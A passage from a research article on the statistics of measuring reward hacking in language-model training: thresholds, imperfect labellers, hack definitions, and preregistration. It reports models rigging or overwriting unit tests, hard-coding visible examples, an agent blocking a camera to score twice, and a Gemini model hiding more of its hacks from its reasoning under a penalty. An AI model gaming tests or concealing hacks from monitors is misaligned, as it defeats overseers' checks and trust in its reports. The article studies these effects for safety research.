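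Whether the mitigation appears to increase or reduce hacking depends on the threshold for counting a run as hacked. If a run counts as hacked above a hack fraction of 10%, the mitigation significantly increases the share of hacked runs (Fisher's test, p = 0.033). If the threshold is 20%, the mitigation significantly reduces that share, with the same p-value. Welch's t-test on the hack fractions gives p = 0.09, and a rank test gives p = 1, because every mitigated run hacks more than five control runs and less than the other five. In these data, the mitigation makes hacking milder but more widespread, and no single test shows both effects.

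None of these numbers reflects how serious a hack is. Special-casing one test input counts as one hack, and so does breaking into another company's servers. If a mitigation might change which hacks a model uses, the researcher needs a separate count for each kind.

### Imperfect labels

In the coding environment, researchers can identify hacks by running the original tests. Many tasks have no such check, so a classifier or another language model has to label the responses. If h is the true hack fraction, the labeller's recall r is the share of hacks it catches, and f is the share of honest responses it wrongly flags, then

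observed rate = r × h + f × (1 − h).

A false-positive rate of 5% is realistic. Wong and colleagues set the detector thresholds in their mitigations so that 5% of the honest responses in a validation set would trigger them. Suppose a labeller has that false-positive rate and a recall of 0.7, and a mitigation cuts hacking from 2% to 0.5%. The observed rate falls only from 6.3% to 5.3%. The fourfold reduction looks small because most of the flagged responses are honest.

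If the labeller's error rates are the same in both conditions, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by r − f, which is 0.65 here. The variation between runs shrinks by the same factor, so a t-test on run averages loses little power when hacking is common. It loses much more when hacking is rare, because false positives add sampling noise. If sampling were the only source of variation, detecting the fall from 2% to 0.5% with 80% power would take about 860 episodes per condition with perfect labels, or about 9,000 with this labeller.

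A researcher who knows r and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

h = (observed rate − f) / (r − f).

This corrects the size of the effect but doesn't restore the lost power. At low hacking rates, it is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the labeller's real false-positive rate were 4.5% and the researcher assumed 5%, the corrected estimate for the mitigated models would be about −0.3%.

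### Errors that differ between conditions

If a mitigation changes the labeller's error rates, it can appear to change the hacking rate when it hasn't. Suppose both conditions hack in 20% of episodes, but the labeller's recall is 0.9 for control runs and 0.6 for mitigated ones. With a 5% false positive rate in both, the observed hacking rates are 22% and 16%, so the mitigation appears to have prevented more than a quarter of the hacking.

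Labelling more episodes makes the wrong figures more precise but doesn't correct them, and training more runs makes a false conclusion more likely. If the observed hack fractions had a standard deviation of five points between runs, a t-test would find a significant reduction about 39% of the time with five runs per condition, 72% with ten and 96% with 20.

Recall depends on which hacks the model produces as well as on the labeller. Suppose a labeller catches 95% of blatant hacks and 25% of subtle ones. Its recall is 90% if 93% of the hacks are blatant, and 60% if half of them are. A mitigation that mostly removes blatant hacks would therefore lower recall even though the labeller hasn't changed.

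This is especially likely if the same detector both triggers the mitigation and scores the result, because training then discourages the hacks the detector catches. In the December 2025 coding experiments, runs that learned to hack saw detector accuracy fall by about 16 points from the start to the end of training, while other runs saw much less decline or none. The researchers had too few runs to establish the cause. Their published hacking rates did not depend on these detectors, because they scored the trained models with the original tests. Other researchers should also keep the two roles separate.

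Google has described a training run in which one measure of hacking improved while another got worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

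A labeller that recognised hacks only when the model mentioned them would have had a recall of about 0.89 at the start and 0.64 at the end. If hacking rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions did, the number of hacks the model mentioned would have fallen by about 10%. A researcher who counted only those hacks would have reported an improvement, and one who counted words would have reported a much larger improvement.

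Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty did not reach the reasoning. In the second run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first. But both were single runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the figures would vary with another seed. Wong and colleagues avoid the problem of a penalty changing the model's reasoning because they train and test their model without written reasoning.

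To find out whether labelling errors differ between conditions, people can check a random sample of episodes from each one. The sample has to include responses the labeller did not flag, because the missed hacks are among them. It should also cover every run, since models may learn different hacks in different runs.

If 20% of episodes are hacks, 500 checked episodes would contain about 100 hacks, enough to estimate recall with a standard error of about five percentage points. In the example above, the estimated recall for the mitigated runs would probably be between 0.5 and 0.7. The corrected hack fraction would then be between 17% and 24%, and the apparent improvement from 22% would no longer be convincing. At a true rate of 0.5%, finding 100 hacks would require checking about 20,000 episodes, so this method is practical only when hacking is fairly common.

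Verdicts and onset steps have the same weakness. With a 5% false positive rate, an observed hack fraction of 50% corresponds to a true fraction of 53% if recall is 0.9 and 82% if recall is 0.6. A fall in recall can therefore make hacking seem to begin later or not at all.

### What counts as a hack

Even with perfect labels, the hack fraction depends on how hacking is defined. For December's unmitigated models, it ranged from 79% to 93% depending on the definition. The table compares Wong and colleagues' narrow definition with Deng and colleagues' broader one.

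| Answer | Wong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passes its own rigged tests but fails the original ones | Hack | Hack |
| Rigs the tests but still fails to earn the reward | Separate label | Hack |
| Solves the problem and also rigs the tests | Separate label | Hack |
| Solves the problem and adds a harmless test function | Separate label | Correct |

Deng and colleagues call a test function harmful if it accepts a placeholder solution that only returns 0, rejects a correct reference solution, or checks less than the original tests. This definition separates a model that writes a reasonable test from one that disables testing. The 93% figure from December counts every answer that overwrote the tests, so it could include some harmless test functions.

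Under the narrow definition, the hack fraction falls when a model gets better at programming, even if it tampers just as often. If Qwen3-4B overwrote the tests in every answer but kept its untrained solve rates of 20% on the standard problems and 49% on the easier ones, its hack fractions would be 80% and 51%, respectively. A mitigation could therefore lower the hack fraction by improving programming, without making the model less inclined to tamper.

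A mitigation can also affect the two measures differently by design. December's filter on successful hacks kept those hacks rare, but the model's other attempts to overwrite the tests increased. Reporting only successful hacks would make the filter look better than reporting all tampering would. The choice of measure mattered less for a penalty triggered by a classifier that read the model's activations. No run with that penalty had more than three successful hacks or ten attempted ones among its roughly 51,000 episodes.

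Deng and colleagues use a much stricter rule for their second loophole. The prompt shows a few example tests, and passing only those earns the full reward. An answer counts as a hack if it passes every visible example and none of the hidden tests. The rule is strict because many answers that pass only the examples are honest mistakes. Before training, such mistakes are much more common than deliberate hard-coding, but hard-coding eventually becomes dominant.

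The strict rule can miss shortcuts that occasionally give the right answer. Deng and colleagues print an example of a shortcut for a problem that asks for the fewest copy and paste operations needed to produce n letters. The code returns 0 if n is 1 and otherwise returns n. That is correct whenever n is prime, so a single hidden test with a prime n would be enough to stop the answer from counting as a hack.

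The narrow definition suits a claim about how often a model is rewarded for work it hasn't done. The broader one is better for a claim about whether a model learned to tamper with its tests, since a correct solution doesn't undo the tampering. If researchers record whether each episode's answer rigged the tests and whether it passed the original ones, they can calculate the results under both definitions without retraining.

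### Models that cannot hack

A low hack fraction may mean only that the model learned very little. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied MONA, a method that limits how far ahead an agent plans and rewards it for actions that an overseer approves. The agent moves around a small grid and is supposed to complete its task once, in view of a camera. Blocking the camera and then scoring twice counts as hacking.

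With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reference agents hacked 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, they never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with classifiers trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

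Heath cautions that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The agent with the 11.9% success rate had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most of the results come from one seed. The lack of hacking may therefore show that the classifier was a good overseer, or that the agent hadn't yet learned to do anything reliably.

This agent hacked in none of its successful episodes, but dividing hacks by successes doesn't rule out lack of skill as the reason. Hacking takes more steps than doing the task once, so an agent that usually fails at the task would probably not complete a hack by chance. A fairer control would be an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent never hacked either, the short training would be enough to explain the result.

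In the coding environment, overwriting the tests is easier than solving most problems, so even a model that programs poorly can hack. But a mitigation that slows learning could still make the model find the loophole later. One of Deng and colleagues' recipes cut the learning rate by more than half, and probably none of its runs reached onset. Calling that recipe safer would be premature without knowing how much programming its models had learned by the same step.

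Wong and colleagues measure how much a trained model has learned by testing it with the loophole closed. They chose tasks on which the model could still improve through honest work, so that the test could detect learning in a mitigated run. If the mitigated models improve about as much as models trained without a loophole, slow learning is unlikely to explain their low hack fraction. If they improve much less, the researcher can train them for longer or compare the two conditions once they solve the same share of problems.

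A model also has to recognise a loophole to exploit it, and small changes to the prompt can affect whether it does. When the December researchers explained in the prompt that the evaluation function should raise errors, the model hacked in about 21% of answers, far less than with their other prompts and loopholes. They ran this variation only once, so the seed could account for some of the gap. Still, a hack fraction measured with one prompt is weak evidence of how often the same recipe would produce hacking with a different prompt.

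### Choosing a measure after seeing the results

A researcher who can choose among several measures, definitions and thresholds can usually find one that favours the mitigation. Suppose a mitigation does nothing and the researcher tests four outcomes at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 19%. Measures taken from the same runs are not independent, which lowers the chance somewhat. By our calculation, it would be about 11% if the test statistics had pairwise correlations of 0.8.

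Trying every possible threshold on the hack fraction and reporting the lowest p-value is enough by itself to raise the false-positive rate of Fisher's test from at most 1.3% to 8.7%. We calculated this for ten runs per condition, assuming no two runs have the same hack fraction.

This can happen to an honest researcher. After seeing the results, the researcher may think it obvious that a run with a hack fraction of 0.24 hadn't really learned to hack, or that the last 50 steps represent the trained model better than the last 20. Either choice could be reasonable, but the researcher might have chosen differently if the results had supported the opposite conclusion.

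The standard correction for multiple tests makes significance hard to reach when runs are few. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with four outcomes, each must reach p = 0.0125. With five runs per condition, Fisher's test and the rank test can reach that threshold only if the two groups separate completely, which gives p = 0.008. With four runs per condition, neither test can reach it.

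A permutation test can correct for a search more precisely. The researcher repeats the entire search for every way of dividing the runs into two groups, and counts how often the best result is at least as good as the real one. In the threshold example, this correction raises the p-value at the best threshold from 0.033 to 0.087. The test accounts for the correlation between measures, but the researcher has to include every measure and threshold they tried.

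Choosing one primary measure before training the runs preserves statistical power, because that measure can be tested at the full 5% level. This is the main idea of preregistration, in which researchers record their analysis plan before they see the data, preferably somewhere public with a date. For a reward hacking experiment, the plan should state the definition of a hack, the episodes that count, any threshold, the statistical test, and what happens to runs that crash or degenerate.

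The plan should also fix the number of runs. A researcher who tests after five runs per condition, and adds five more only if the result isn't significant, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%.

A plan made too early can commit the researcher to a poor measure. If the untrained model already hacks in 40% of its answers, a verdict on each run may be useless. A few pilot runs without the mitigation can reveal this and show whether hacking tends to take over completely or spread gradually. These runs contain no information about the mitigation's effect, so the researcher can use them to choose the measure without favouring either result. The researcher should then exclude them from the final comparison. Otherwise, the researcher might set the threshold just below the lowest control run and then use that run as evidence.

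Some claims need two measures, such as the claim that a mitigation reduces hacking and also preserves honest performance. The researcher can require success on both. This doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because a lucky result on one measure isn't enough, but it does reduce power. If each measure has 80% power and the results are independent, the experiment would succeed on both only 64% of the time.

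The researcher should report the other measures regardless of the results. If the effect is not significant on the primary measure but is significant on the onset step, that is a reason to train new runs with the onset step as the primary measure. In the invented experiment with 15% hacking in every mitigated run, a planned test on the mean would not have been significant, but readers could still have seen from the individual hack fractions that the mitigation made hacking milder but more widespread. With ten runs per condition, a paper can print all these values in a table of 20 rows.
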